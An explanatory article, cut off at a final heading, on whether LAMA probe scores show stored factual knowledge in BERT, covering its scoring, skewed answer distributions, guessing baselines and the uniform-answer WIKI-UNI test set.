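# Do LAMA scores show stored knowledge? Skewed answers and factual recall in masked language models

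## What does a LAMA score measure?

LAMA (Language Model Analysis) tests how much factual knowledge a language model holds. The model fills the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and its score is the share of blanks where its first choice matches the listed word. But a model can get a blank right without any information about the person or thing in the sentence. For example, Rome is a sensible guess for anyone with an Italian name and is sometimes correct.

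*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA test and reported surprisingly good results for BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tried BERT on WIKI-UNI, a comparison set in which every answer is equally frequent, and concluded that BERT's LAMA scores came mostly from guessing. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how LAMA turns a fact into a question and a set of answers into a score.

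### From a fact to a question

BERT is a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, split their training text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 30,000 and chose 15% of the token positions at random. They replaced the original token with a special mask token at 80% of these positions, and at the rest they either put in a random token or kept the original. For each chosen position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the original token more probable. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million weights.

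Suppose the hidden word is the city in a sentence about someone's birth. Information about that person improves the prediction, but so does a general tendency to expect London or Paris after "was born in". Training strengthens both because both improve the prediction, and the procedure does not distinguish between them.

Each fact in LAMA is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence). The model has to supply the object, in this case Florence. Petroni and colleagues wrote one prompt by hand for each relation, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the answer. With Conti's name in the slot, the prompt for place of birth reads "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___".

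BERT then assigns a probability to each token that could fill the blank. Petroni and colleagues wanted to compare models with different vocabularies, so they ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared. For Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first, followed by Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Rome and Florence both had a log probability of −1.8, or about 17% each if the logarithms are natural. The question still counts as a miss because Rome ranked first.

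The model ranks all 21,000 tokens, not just a list of cities, and its first choice must match the listed answer exactly. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the listed answer is "dog" and BERT-large's first choice was "dogs", which counts as a miss. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", it ranked Manila first and the listed answer, Philippines, second, followed by February and December, which also fit the sentence grammatically.

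### The T-REx part

LAMA draws on four sources. Google-RE supplies dates of birth, places of birth and places of death. ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements, and SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, supplies 305 questions rewritten as sentences with a blank. T-REx is the fourth source and the largest. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) notes that later research has used the T-REx part almost exclusively, and that an unqualified "LAMA score" usually means a score on that part.

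The underlying resource, *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), matches 11 million triples from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, with the text of 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts. The matching is automatic and assumes that a passage mentioning the things a triple connects probably expresses the triple, an assumption known as distant supervision. The matches can be loose. In a sample record on the *T-REx* project page, the triple gives Catalan as the official language of Andorra. The abstract contains a sentence to that effect, but the software attached the triple to the opening sentence, where "Catalan" only labels the local form of the country's name.

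Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations from T-REx and sampled at most 1,000 facts for each, which gave 34,039 facts in all. T-REx aligns its facts with Wikipedia text, and BERT trained on Wikipedia, so the training data probably included each fact in some wording. Petroni and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97.8% for the alignment, but Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, call the quality of T-REx "rather low" and blame the tool that identified the entities.

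Every answer must also be a single token. Petroni and colleagues imposed this limit because generating several tokens requires extra settings, such as how many candidate phrases to keep at each step, which would blur what the test is supposed to measure. The limit narrows the range of answers. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 UN member countries and found that it would exclude 32% of them for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, which splits "Togo", for example, into two tokens. Kalo and Fichtel point out that the remaining answers are all very frequent words, so the answers to LAMA's geographical questions are often countries or large, well-known cities. A guesser therefore has far fewer plausible options than in a test that includes villages.

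### From answers to a score

The standard measure is precision at one, or P@1. A fact scores 1 if the listed answer is the model's top-ranked token and 0 otherwise. The scores are averaged first within each relation and then across relations. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, give a formula for this that amounts to

$$\text{P@1} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{n_N}\right)$$

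where $N$ is the number of relations (41 for T-REx), $n_1$ the number of facts in the first relation and $c_1$ the number of those facts for which the model ranks the listed answer first, and so on for the other relations. (Zhong and colleagues call this a micro-average, a name that more often means an average over all facts pooled together. The formula gives each relation the same weight, however many facts it has.)

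The papers disagree about how LAMA scores a question with several true answers. Petroni and colleagues say that before ranking, they remove every other valid answer found in the data, so that none of these can push the listed answer down. Wiland and colleagues say that LAMA counts such answers as errors. In their example, the question asks which country shares a border with Germany, and Denmark is marked wrong because the listed answer is Poland. Kalo and Fichtel describe the scoring the same way. In their example, English counts as a correct answer for Barack Obama's languages but Indonesian does not, though Wikidata lists both.

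These accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because a filter can only remove answers that are in the data. Kalo and Fichtel found more than one listed answer for just 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 queries, about 3%. Yet well over a third of the facts belong to relations in which a subject can have several answers. For example, the listed answer for "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___" is Uganda. BERT-large ranked India first, which is also true, but the filter removes India only if the data include that triple. A related problem would remain even if the list were perfect. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) suggests that many LAMA sentences have plausible completions that nobody specified as correct, since a factual statement can usually continue in more than one way.

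### The original results

BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx and the smaller BERT-base 31.1%. The best of the other language models, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3%. Petroni and colleagues also tested a relation extraction system, a program that reads sentences and pulls triples out of them. They gave it the sentences that T-REx had matched to the test facts, along with an "oracle" for entity linking, the step that decides which person or place a name refers to. If the system extracted any triple of the right relation from a sentence, the oracle attached the correct subject and answer to it. The system scored 33.8% with the oracle and 6.1% with plain string matching instead. The same results include a baseline that always gives a relation's most frequent answer.

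| Relation type | Relations | Facts | BERT-large P@1 | Relation extraction with oracle P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 (such as capital of) | 2 | 937 | 74.5% | 10.0% |
| N-1 (such as place of birth) | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| N-M (such as shares border with) | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3% | 36.7% |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3% | 33.8% |

In a 1-1 relation each subject has its own answer. In an N-1 relation many subjects share an answer, as many people share a birthplace, and in an N-M relation a subject can also have several answers. The overall scores in the bottom row are nearly tied, but BERT-large is far ahead on the two 1-1 relations and well behind on the N-M ones. Because the overall score averages the 41 relations equally, the two 1-1 relations contribute 3.6 of BERT-large's 32.3 points (2 × 74.5 ÷ 41), although they hold under 3% of the facts. Favouring common answers gains a model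 almost nothing on these two relations, since no answer is correct for many subjects, but it can raise scores on the other 39, which supply the remaining 28.7 points.

Petroni and colleagues argued that these figures are a lower bound on what the models know, because a model might miss a fact because of the prompt's wording. They had written one prompt per relation, and for some relations they could find other wordings that worked better or worse with a given model. They compared this with a conventional database, which stores a relation under a single name, so a user who asks for "is-working-for" when the database has "works-for" gets nothing back, even if the fact is stored. The rankings give the argument some support, since BERT had the listed answer among its top ten tokens for around 60% of the T-REx facts, and among its top hundred for 80%.

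### Two senses of "knows"

The lower-bound claim depends on what "know" means. For Petroni and colleagues, a model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the hidden answer in a sentence that expresses the fact, however it arrives at that answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), which compares the use of "knowledge" in language-model research with its use in philosophy, adds that a single successful wording is enough under this approach. In this sense the lower bound holds almost by definition, because trying more prompts can add facts to the total but never remove any.

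The dispute over LAMA concerns a stronger sense of knowing, in which a model knows a fact only if information about that particular subject, stored in its weights, produces the answer. Conti's birthplace shows how much this can differ from the operational definition. BERT-large's top five candidates were all Italian cities, and the top three were almost level. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that had picked up "Italian" from the name and had little other information to use. If Florence had scored slightly higher than Rome, the operational definition would have counted the fact as known, even though the weights would have contained almost the same information. Some questions do not even require a guess about nationality. A T-REx record on Hugging Face's *LAMA* dataset card has the subject "president of the French Republic", the prompt pattern "is a legal term in", and the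 answer France.

Petroni and colleagues recognised this difficulty. BERT-large beat the relation extraction system on the Google-RE facts, but they warned that "this does not mean it does so for the right reasons", since the model could have learned associations from words that occur together. They also found that BERT-large's precision on T-REx rose with the number of times the answer appeared in its training text, but not with the number of times the subject did. If precision came mainly from information about subjects, we would expect it to be higher for frequent subjects. This result is evidence against the stronger reading, though it is only a correlation, and facts with common answers might be easier for other reasons.

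Philosophers have mostly held that a lucky guess is not knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues describe two explanations. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief and excludes lucky guesses because they aren't beliefs, which must cohere with other beliefs. Robert Nozick's account, as they present it, excludes guesses because they aren't justified. Fierro and colleagues place LAMA-style work loosely under Sartwell's account, but object that it tests predictions in isolation and never checks whether they cohere.

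*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test for the stronger sense. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have filled in Sweden because the name sounds Swedish. In the paper's datasets, a correct prediction counts as exact recall only if it stays among the model's top three across at least five paraphrases. It must also be free of three known shortcuts (an overlap between the subject's name and the answer, a telling personal name, and a prompt that favours the answer by itself), and the subject must be popular enough for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact. When the researchers traced which parts of the models contributed to a prediction, the middle layers mattered most for exact recall and the late layers for guesses and shortcuts. The distinction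 therefore seems to reflect a difference in how the models work, at least in GPT-2 XL and the two sizes of Llama 2 they studied.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, go further by changing the training text. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed chosen facts, then asked it about those facts in Persian. The model appeared to carry over many more facts from English when the wrong options were drawn at random than when they were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. A Persian name helps the model rule out random options but does little to help it choose between Iranian cities.

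In the stronger sense, the score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Let *K* be the share of facts that a model holds, *M* the share that it holds but misses under the given prompt, and *G* the share that it gets right without holding them. Its score is *K* − *M* + *G*, which is a lower bound on *K* only if *G* is no larger than *M*. Because prompts are imperfect, *M* is above zero, but this doesn't limit the size of *G*.

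There is good evidence that *M* can be large, though it comes from newer models than BERT. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95–98% of 2,150 facts when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer. Without extra reasoning steps, the same models could not recall 25–33% of the facts when the questions varied in wording and direction. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three models on 1,700 questions and found that their internal states revealed more about the right answers than their outputs did, with an average relative gap of 40%.

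But *G* can also be large. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as known. They judged that 510 of the predictions probably relied on shortcuts.

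## How well can a constant guess do on LAMA?

The simplest way to get facts right without knowing them is to ignore the subject and always give the same answer, such as "French" for everyone's native language. This strategy's score is called the constant-answer baseline. Within a relation, it equals the share of test facts that have the repeated answer. It therefore depends only on the relation's answer distribution, which is how often each answer is correct.

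### How concentrated the answers are

Cao and colleagues found that in the T-REx part of LAMA, a relation's most frequent answer is correct for 22.04% of its facts on average. The top three answers cover 39.37% and the top five 48.03%. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) count an average of about 830 facts and 151 different answers per relation. If a relation had 151 equally common answers, the top five would cover only 3.3% of its facts.

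Some relations have a head answer, one that is correct for an unusually large share of the facts. Wiland and colleagues give the most extreme case, the continent relation, where Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions. Keleg and Magdy (2023) found in *DLAMA* that in mLAMA, a translated version of LAMA, French was the answer for 60.14% of the native-language facts and Islam for 53.7% of the religion facts.

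Jazz is the most common correct answer for musical genre, but published figures disagree about its share. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, put it at over 70%. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested a prompt that made BERT-base answer "jazz" for more than 95% of the genre facts. It scored 55.3%, which suggests that jazz's share is about 55%. If jazz were correct for over 70% of the facts, the prompt would have scored at least 65%.

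### Where the skew comes from

Part of the skew comes from Wikidata. Volunteers write its entries, and they fill in some fields more often for some kinds of subject than for others. English and Mandarin both have far more native speakers than French, so the 60% figure probably reflects whose entries include a native language rather than how many people speak each one.

T-REx matches triples with English Wikipedia abstracts, which may favour Western subjects. Keleg and Magdy checked 26 relations that involve people or places and found that 57.1% of the T-REx triples concerned 21 Western countries, compared with 63.6% of the LAMA facts. They suggest that LAMA's single-token rule might explain the increase, but their table supports a different explanation, which is LAMA's cap of 1,000 facts per relation. The country relation supplies over a quarter of those T-REx triples, and only 44.0% of its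 triples are Western, so it lowers the overall Western share in T-REx. The cap prevents this in LAMA. If each of the 26 relations counts equally, the Western share averages about 63% in T-REx and 62% in LAMA.

The single-token rule, which excludes every answer of two or more words, seems to have changed some individual relations a great deal. The Western share of the genre facts is 17.0% in T-REx and 58.8% in LAMA, while for religion it falls from 45.5% to 14.8%. X-FACTR, a later test that also samples T-REx but allows longer answers, stays close to its source on both (18.3% and 48.0%), so random sampling is unlikely to have caused the shifts. Under the rule, "heavy metal" cannot be a genre in LAMA, "Catholic Church" cannot be a religion, and neither North America nor South America can be a continent. Jazz, Islam and Antarctica remain, and each makes up a larger share of the answers as a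 result.

The single-token rule cannot fully explain LAMA's narrow range of answers. Jiang and colleagues collected a separate set of facts directly from Wikidata for the same 41 relations, also with only single-token answers. Their set had about 355 different answers per relation, more than twice as many as LAMA. Some other step in building LAMA, perhaps the matching with Wikipedia abstracts, must also have narrowed the range.

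Wiland and colleagues link the Antarctica figure to random sampling. A random draw from Wikidata is as likely to pick an obscure island as a well-known country, so a category with many minor entries can dominate a relation. Many subjects in the continent relation are small islands, including Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, both near Antarctica. Few texts other than encyclopedias are likely to mention them. The answer distribution therefore follows the number of database entries, which can differ greatly from how often people write about each place.

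### The baseline in the original results

Petroni and colleagues reported a constant-answer baseline, which ranks words by how often they are a relation's listed answer and uses that ranking for every subject. It scored 22.03% on T-REx, almost the same as Cao and colleagues' 22.04%, because both figures measure the average share of the most frequent answer.

On T-REx, the constant guess scored 22.0%, which was 10.3 points below BERT-large (32.3%) but higher than all four language models outside the BERT family. A constant guess does much worse on the other parts of LAMA. It scored 4.4% on Google-RE, where BERT-large scored 10.5%, and 4.8% on ConceptNet, where BERT-large scored 19.2%.

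BERT-large's lead over the baseline depends heavily on the relation type. On the two 1-1 relations, where repeating one answer is rarely correct, the baseline scored 1.78% and BERT-large scored 74.5%. BERT must be using the subject to score that high, although the subject's name sometimes contains the answer, as in "the capital of Sarajevo Canton". On N-1 relations the baseline scored 23.85%, about ten points behind BERT-large, and on N-M relations it scored 21.95%, little more than two points behind.

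Of BERT-large's overall lead, the two 1-1 relations contribute about 3.5 points, the 23 N-1 relations 5.8 and the 16 N-M relations only 0.9.

However, this baseline has an advantage over BERT because it picks its answers by counting the test answers themselves. Someone who had never seen LAMA would be unlikely to guess that Antarctica is the answer to most of its continent questions. Petroni and colleagues accordingly describe the baseline as an upper bound for a model that always gives the same answers, so its score doesn't show how well anyone could guess without seeing the test.

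### Guessing from other facts

Zhong and colleagues removed this advantage by building two guessers from training facts that do not appear in LAMA. Other researchers had already collected these facts, about 1,000 per relation, from Wikidata and T-REx. The first guesser always gives the most frequent answer in a relation's training facts.

The second uses Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that also takes account of the words in the subject's name. It starts with how common each answer is, then adjusts for how often each word in the name occurs with that answer, treating the words as independent pieces of evidence. For a candidate answer $o$ and a name made up of the words $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the score is

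$$\text{score}(o) = P(o) \times P(w_1 \mid o) \times P(w_2 \mid o) \times \dots$$

where $P(o)$ is the answer's share of the relation's training facts and $P(w \mid o)$ is how common the word $w$ is in the names of subjects that have this answer. The guesser picks the answer with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues add one to every word count, so a word that never occurred with an answer lowers that answer's score but does not reduce it to zero. (They write the word terms as $P(o \mid w)$, but the formula that they give for them calculates the probability of a word given an answer.)

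| Method | 1-1 | N-1 | N-M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent test answer | 1.8% | 23.9% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Most frequent training answer | 0.2% | 23.2% | 11.0% | 17.3% |
| Naive Bayes on training facts | 0.3% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT-base | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |

When the constant guess is the most frequent answer in the training data instead of the test data, its score falls from 22.0% to 17.3%. Almost all of the loss comes from the N-M relations, where the score halves because the most frequent training answer is often not the most frequent one in LAMA. On N-1 relations the two guesses score nearly the same, so the skew there is not specific to LAMA's sample, and anyone with a modest number of other facts from the same sources could exploit it.

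Naive Bayes reaches 24.6%, more than the constant guess chosen using the test answers, although it was trained only on lists of names and answers, not on text. In the "member of" relation, for example, the most frequent training answer is correct for just 2.2% of the LAMA facts, but Naive Bayes scores 59.6%. It appears to have learned that a subject with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. In "manufacturer", the score rises from 8.9% to 62.0%, because names such as Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe include the manufacturer.

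When a name offers no useful clue, the method relies on frequency, which sometimes produces absurd answers. It placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, and gave Lyon as a neighbour of Honduras.

BERT-base scores 67.1% on "member of" and 85.5% on "manufacturer". It beats Naive Bayes on both, but a method that uses only word counts can reach much of each score. The margin is also small across all N-M relations, at 2.9 points. On LAMA-UHN, a version of the test without the most revealing names, a constant guess chosen from the test answers scores 23.8% and BERT-base only 21.8%.

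Zhong and colleagues' results show that BERT and a constant guesser often succeed on different relations, so the guesser's score does not mean that BERT behaves the same way.

| Relation | Most frequent training answer | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72.3% | 25.4% |
| Native language | 60.1% | 72.2% |
| Genre | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Religion | 53.7% | 0.6% |
| Position played in a team | 41.7% | 0.5% |
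| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 85.5% |
| Named after | 1.6% | 61.4% |

A constant guess beats BERT-base by more than 40 points in four of these relations, but some of BERT-base's failures come more from the prompts than from missing facts. For Snowdon, the continent prompt is "Snowdon is located in ___", and BERT-base predicted "Wales", which is true but counts as a miss. The religion prompt includes the phrase "is affiliated with the ___ religion". Keleg and Magdy, who studied a multilingual version of BERT, point out that this wording fits "Muslim" or "Christian", but nearly all the listed answers are nouns such as "Islam".

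### Why subtraction does not isolate knowledge

BERT-large scores 32.3% on LAMA and a constant guess scores 22.0%, but the 10.3-point difference is not a good measure of what BERT-large knows, because subtracting the constant guess's score can remove credit for facts that a model does know. For example, a model that knew every native language in LAMA would score 100% on that relation. Subtracting the 60% that it could get by always answering "French" would leave it with 40%, and no credit for what it knew about French speakers. Over all 41 relations, a perfect model would get credit for only 78%.

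The arithmetic explains why. Facts that both the model and the baseline get right cancel out, so

$$\text{model's score} - \text{baseline} = \text{share only the model gets right} - \text{share only the baseline gets right}$$

This difference can be negative, so it isn't a share of facts. For BERT-base on genre, it is −54.6 points. For BERT-large on the whole of T-REx, the difference is 10.3 points, but the share of facts that the model gets right and the constant guess gets wrong could be anywhere from 10.3% to 32.3%. Even those facts need not be stored knowledge, since the model may have guessed them from a name.

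The facts that both the model and the baseline get right are also hard to interpret. For "Bailey Peninsula is located in ___", BERT-large correctly ranked Antarctica first with a probability of about 25% (again assuming natural logarithms), followed by Bermuda with 11%. BERT-large may have stored something about this peninsula, or it may only have associated the word "peninsula" with remote places. Subtracting the baseline would discard the correct answer in either case.

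Zhong and colleagues list several things that can lead a model to a correct prediction, including the frequency of the answer, an association with a word in the subject's name and information about the particular subject. They conclude that their analysis cannot show which of these a model used. Keleg and Magdy reach a similar conclusion about the religion questions in mLAMA, where a model that favours "Islam" scores well even if it has stored nothing about the subjects.

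The remainder also depends on which baseline is subtracted. BERT-base scores 31.1%, which is 13.8 points above guessing the most frequent training answer, 9.1 above guessing the most frequent test answer and 6.5 above Naive Bayes. Correcting for chance therefore requires an account of how the model answers when it lacks the fact, and none of these baselines provides one.

Jiang and colleagues instead calculated accuracy separately for each answer in a relation and averaged the results with equal weight, however many facts each answer had. A constant guess gets one answer completely right and all the others completely wrong, so its score fell from 22.0% to 2.2%. BERT-base's score fell much less, from 31.1% to 22.8%, which is strong evidence that it does more than repeat common answers. But under this average, a lucky guess on an answer with a single test fact can raise the score as much as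 getting hundreds of facts right for another answer.

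## How is a test set with uniform answers built?

Jiang and colleagues' average changes how much each fact counts but keeps the same questions. Cao and colleagues instead changed the questions by building WIKI-UNI, a uniform-answer set, in which each answer of a relation is correct equally often. WIKI-UNI has the same 41 relations as LAMA, and they tested BERT on both sets with the same prompts, so the intended difference is the answer distribution.

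The comparison uses the prediction distribution, which is how often a model gives each answer across a relation's test facts. Suppose London is the correct birthplace for 10% of the people in one set and 1% of the people in another. A model that has stored people's birthplaces would answer "London" about ten times as often on the first set, while a model that answers "London" only because the word often follows "was born in" would do so about equally often on both. Cao and colleagues expected a reliable model to behave like the first one and "generate different responses to different knowledge queries".

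### The procedure

Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI as follows:

1. They collected the Wikidata triples that belong to LAMA's 41 relations.
2. For each relation, they randomly sampled 50,000 triples with a single-token answer.
3. They removed triples whose answer was not in the model's vocabulary.
4. They grouped the remaining triples by answer and counted the triples in each group.
5. They took the median of these counts.
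6. They randomly cut every group above the median down to the median, and deleted every group below it.

Groups of exactly median size keep all their facts. Every remaining answer within a relation therefore has the same number of facts, but this number can differ between relations.

The resulting test set has about 70,000 facts, roughly twice as many as LAMA's 34,000. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the same data and reports 69,761 facts. The samples held at most 2.05 million triples (41 relations × 50,000), so at least 3.4% of them are in the test set. The true share is probably higher, because relations such as "capital of" are unlikely to have 50,000 triples.

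Because of the third step, each vocabulary needs its own version of the set. Cao and colleagues made one for BERT and a slightly different one for RoBERTa, a later masked language model. A vocabulary filter removes whole answers, so the remaining answers would stay balanced even if it ran last. But running it before the balancing can change the median and therefore which answers remain.

The filter can also be applied in more than one way. Wiland and colleagues calculate that a single-token rule for RoBERTa would remove 63% of the facts in an average LAMA relation and every fact in the musical instrument relation. Yet Cao and colleagues report a RoBERTa result for that relation. A likely explanation is that RoBERTa's vocabulary stores many words together with the space before them, so a word can be one token in the middle of a sentence but several when it stands alone. The two groups may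 have checked different forms.

### Why the group size matters

In an invented example, a relation has seven answers, which are correct for 400, 90, 12, 5, 3, 1 and 1 facts. The median count is 5, so the procedure keeps five facts for each of the four most common answers and deletes the other three. This leaves 20 of the original 512 facts and lowers the best possible score for always giving the same answer from 78% (400 ÷ 512) to 25% (5 ÷ 20).

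The median is only one possible target. The same relation would come out very differently with other group sizes:

| Facts per answer | Answers kept | Facts kept | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 7 | 512 | 78% |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 20% |
| 5 (the median) | 4 | 20 | 25% |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 33% |
| 90 | 2 | 180 | 50% |

In this example, larger groups give more facts but leave fewer answers, which makes guessing easier. Using the median group size keeps at least half of the answers, but it may leave too few facts per answer to be useful.

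If the counts were 400, 90, 12, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for example, the median would be 1, and all seven answers would stay in the set with one fact each. A single question would then account for 14 percentage points of the relation's score, and one randomly chosen fact would represent the 400 that shared the most common answer. The median falls to 1 whenever more than half of the answers occur only once, which can easily happen in data with a few very common answers and many rare ones. The set need not be small, since a relation with 2,000 answers would still have 2,000 facts, but it would give little evidence of how well the model does on any particular answer.

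The median also determines how obscure the answers are. With a median of 5, the procedure removes the rarest answers from the test. If the median is 1, no answers are deleted, and most of the test consists of answers that occurred once in the sample.

### How uniform WIKI-UNI is

The balancing worked as intended within relations. In the BERT version, a relation's most frequent answer covers 1.68% of its facts on average, compared with 22.04% in LAMA. The top three answers together cover 5.03%, and the top five cover 7.78%. In the RoBERTa version, the most frequent answer covers 1.84%.

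These averages also suggest how many answers remain. When all answers are equally common, the top three should cover three times as much as the top one, and they do. The top five should cover five times as much, or 8.40%, but they cover only 7.78%. One relation with only four answers would produce almost exactly this gap. Each answer would cover 25% of the relation's facts, so the top five would cover 100%, not 125%. Averaged over 41 relations, the missing 25 points come to 0.61. The relation is probably continent, which has few possible answers. A constant guess would still score 25% on it and would average about 1.1% on the other 40 relations, as if each had around 90 answers.

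A guesser with no access to the test answers also loses most of its score on WIKI-UNI. Xu and colleagues hid the subject from BERT-base, recorded its top answer to each of LAMA's prompts, and used that answer for every fact in the relation. It was correct for 5.23% of the LAMA facts and 1.05% of the WIKI-UNI facts, averaged over relations.

The relations are much less even in size. Wiland and colleagues found that seven of the 41 relations hold over half of WIKI-UNI's facts, so those seven must average about 5,000 facts or more, while the other 34 average about 1,000 or fewer. The procedure does not cap relations at 1,000 facts as LAMA does, so a relation's final size is its median multiplied by its number of surviving answers.

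P@1 gives every relation the same weight, so the seven large ones do not dominate the score, as they would if all the facts were pooled. But this also means that a result based on few facts counts as much as one based on thousands. To judge how serious this is, a reader would need the number of facts in each relation, which Cao and colleagues do not give in their paper. They released their code as LANKA, with the data as a separate download. The documentation has commands for recalculating the precision scores and the coverage of the top answers, but it does not list relation sizes either.

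A model can still guess from the subject's name when the answers are uniform. In "New York University is located in ___ city", for example, the name contains the answer. Cao and colleagues made additional versions of both sets without such overlaps, and Li and colleagues' counts imply that 8.6% of WIKI-UNI's facts had one, compared with 13.0% in their version of LAMA. Removing these facts can upset the balance, because some answers appear in subjects' names more often than others, and the groups would then need cutting again. Less direct clues, such as an Italian name in a question about birthplace, would remain.

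Finally, WIKI-UNI's facts are a new sample from Wikidata. T-REx matched LAMA's facts with Wikipedia text, but Cao and colleagues do not describe doing this for WIKI-UNI, so BERT's training text may contain fewer of WIKI-UNI's facts. This possible difference complicates any comparison of scores on the two sets.

### Balancing LAMA's own facts

One way to avoid this complication is to subsample LAMA by applying the same cuts to its existing facts. Every question in the balanced set would then also be in the original, and the model would answer it the same way, so any change in the score would come only from the choice of facts.

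LAMA is too small to cut down to a test set with uniform answers. Jiang and colleagues count about 830 facts and 151 answers in an average relation. If the top five answers account for 48% of the facts, the other 146 share about 430, or roughly three each. Those facts are probably unevenly distributed too, so the median answer may often have only one or two. Keeping one fact per answer would leave about 6,200 facts, or 18% of LAMA, and the score would depend on which facts were randomly drawn.

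A less drastic option is to cut only the largest groups. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, faced the same shortage when balancing the facts they used to train prompts. They had 800 facts per relation and, to avoid losing too many, reduced only the two largest groups to the size of the third. In the invented relation with seven answers, this would leave groups of 12, 12, 12, 5, 3, 1 and 1. All seven answers would remain, with 46 facts instead of the 20 left by the median rule. The answers would still not be uniform, but most of the advantage of guessing would be gone, since the best constant guess would score 26%, hardly more than the 25% under the median rule.

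Reweighting keeps all the facts. Jiang and colleagues, for example, calculate per-answer recall, the share of each answer's facts that the model gets right, and average it with equal weight for every answer. A constant guess then scores 14% on the invented relation, just as it would with one fact per answer. If researchers drew one fact per answer many times and averaged the scores, the result would approach Jiang and colleagues' figure, but reweighting gives that figure directly.

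But it cannot create information about rare answers. In the invented relation, an answer with a single fact has the same weight as the answer with 400, so that one fact counts 400 times as much as each of the others. A standard measure of how much unequal weights reduce the precision of an average is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\text{sum of the weights})^2}{\text{sum of the squared weights}}$$

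For this relation it is about 19, so the reweighted score is about as noisy as one based on 19 equally weighted facts, even though the model has answered 512 questions. The median rule leaves 20 facts, so the noise is similar, but it tests only four of the seven answers.

Cao and colleagues could also have used either method to compare prediction distributions. A model that ignores the subject gives the same answer to every question in a relation, so its prediction distribution stays the same however researchers select or weight the facts. If a model knows the facts, its predictions should become more even as the correct answers do. The advantage of the new Wikidata sample was its size, with about 70,000 facts instead of the roughly 6,200 that LAMA could supply with one fact per answer.

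## What happens to precision when the answers are uniform?

BERT-large scored 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, so it lost almost half of its precision when the answers were uniform. Cao and colleagues used the original hand-written prompts for both sets. (Petroni and colleagues had reported 32.3% for BERT-large on LAMA. Cao and colleagues do not explain why their figure is lower, but the difference is small compared with the drop.)

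To find out what had changed, they compared how often the most common correct answers occur in each set with how often BERT-large gave its own most common answers, averaging over the 41 relations.

| | Top one | Top three | Top five | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, LAMA | 22.04% | 39.37% | 48.03% | – |
| Correct answers, WIKI-UNI | 1.68% | 5.03% | 7.78% | – |
| BERT-large's predictions, LAMA | 31.09% | 49.21% | 57.93% | 30.36% |
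| BERT-large's predictions, WIKI-UNI | 27.12% | 44.19% | 52.18% | 16.47% |

The rows for predictions count every answer BERT-large gave, right or wrong. On LAMA, for example, its most common answer within a relation made up 31.09% of its answers on average.

BERT-large's five most common predictions made up 57.93% of all its predictions on the skewed set and 52.18% on the uniform set, a drop of less than 6 points. If the model had answered every query correctly, that share would have dropped by about 40 points, from 48.03% to 7.78%.

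### Place of birth

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with the place-of-birth relation. BERT-large's predictions have nearly the same distribution on both sets, and both distributions resemble that of LAMA's correct answers, which are concentrated in a few cities.

That resemblance raises BERT-large's precision on LAMA and lowers it on WIKI-UNI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that BERT-large answers "London" for 15% of the people in each set. If 10% of the people in LAMA were born in London, up to two-thirds of those answers could be right. If only 1% of the people in WIKI-UNI were born there, at most one in fifteen could be right, even if BERT-large answered "London" for every one of them.

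### What the correlations show

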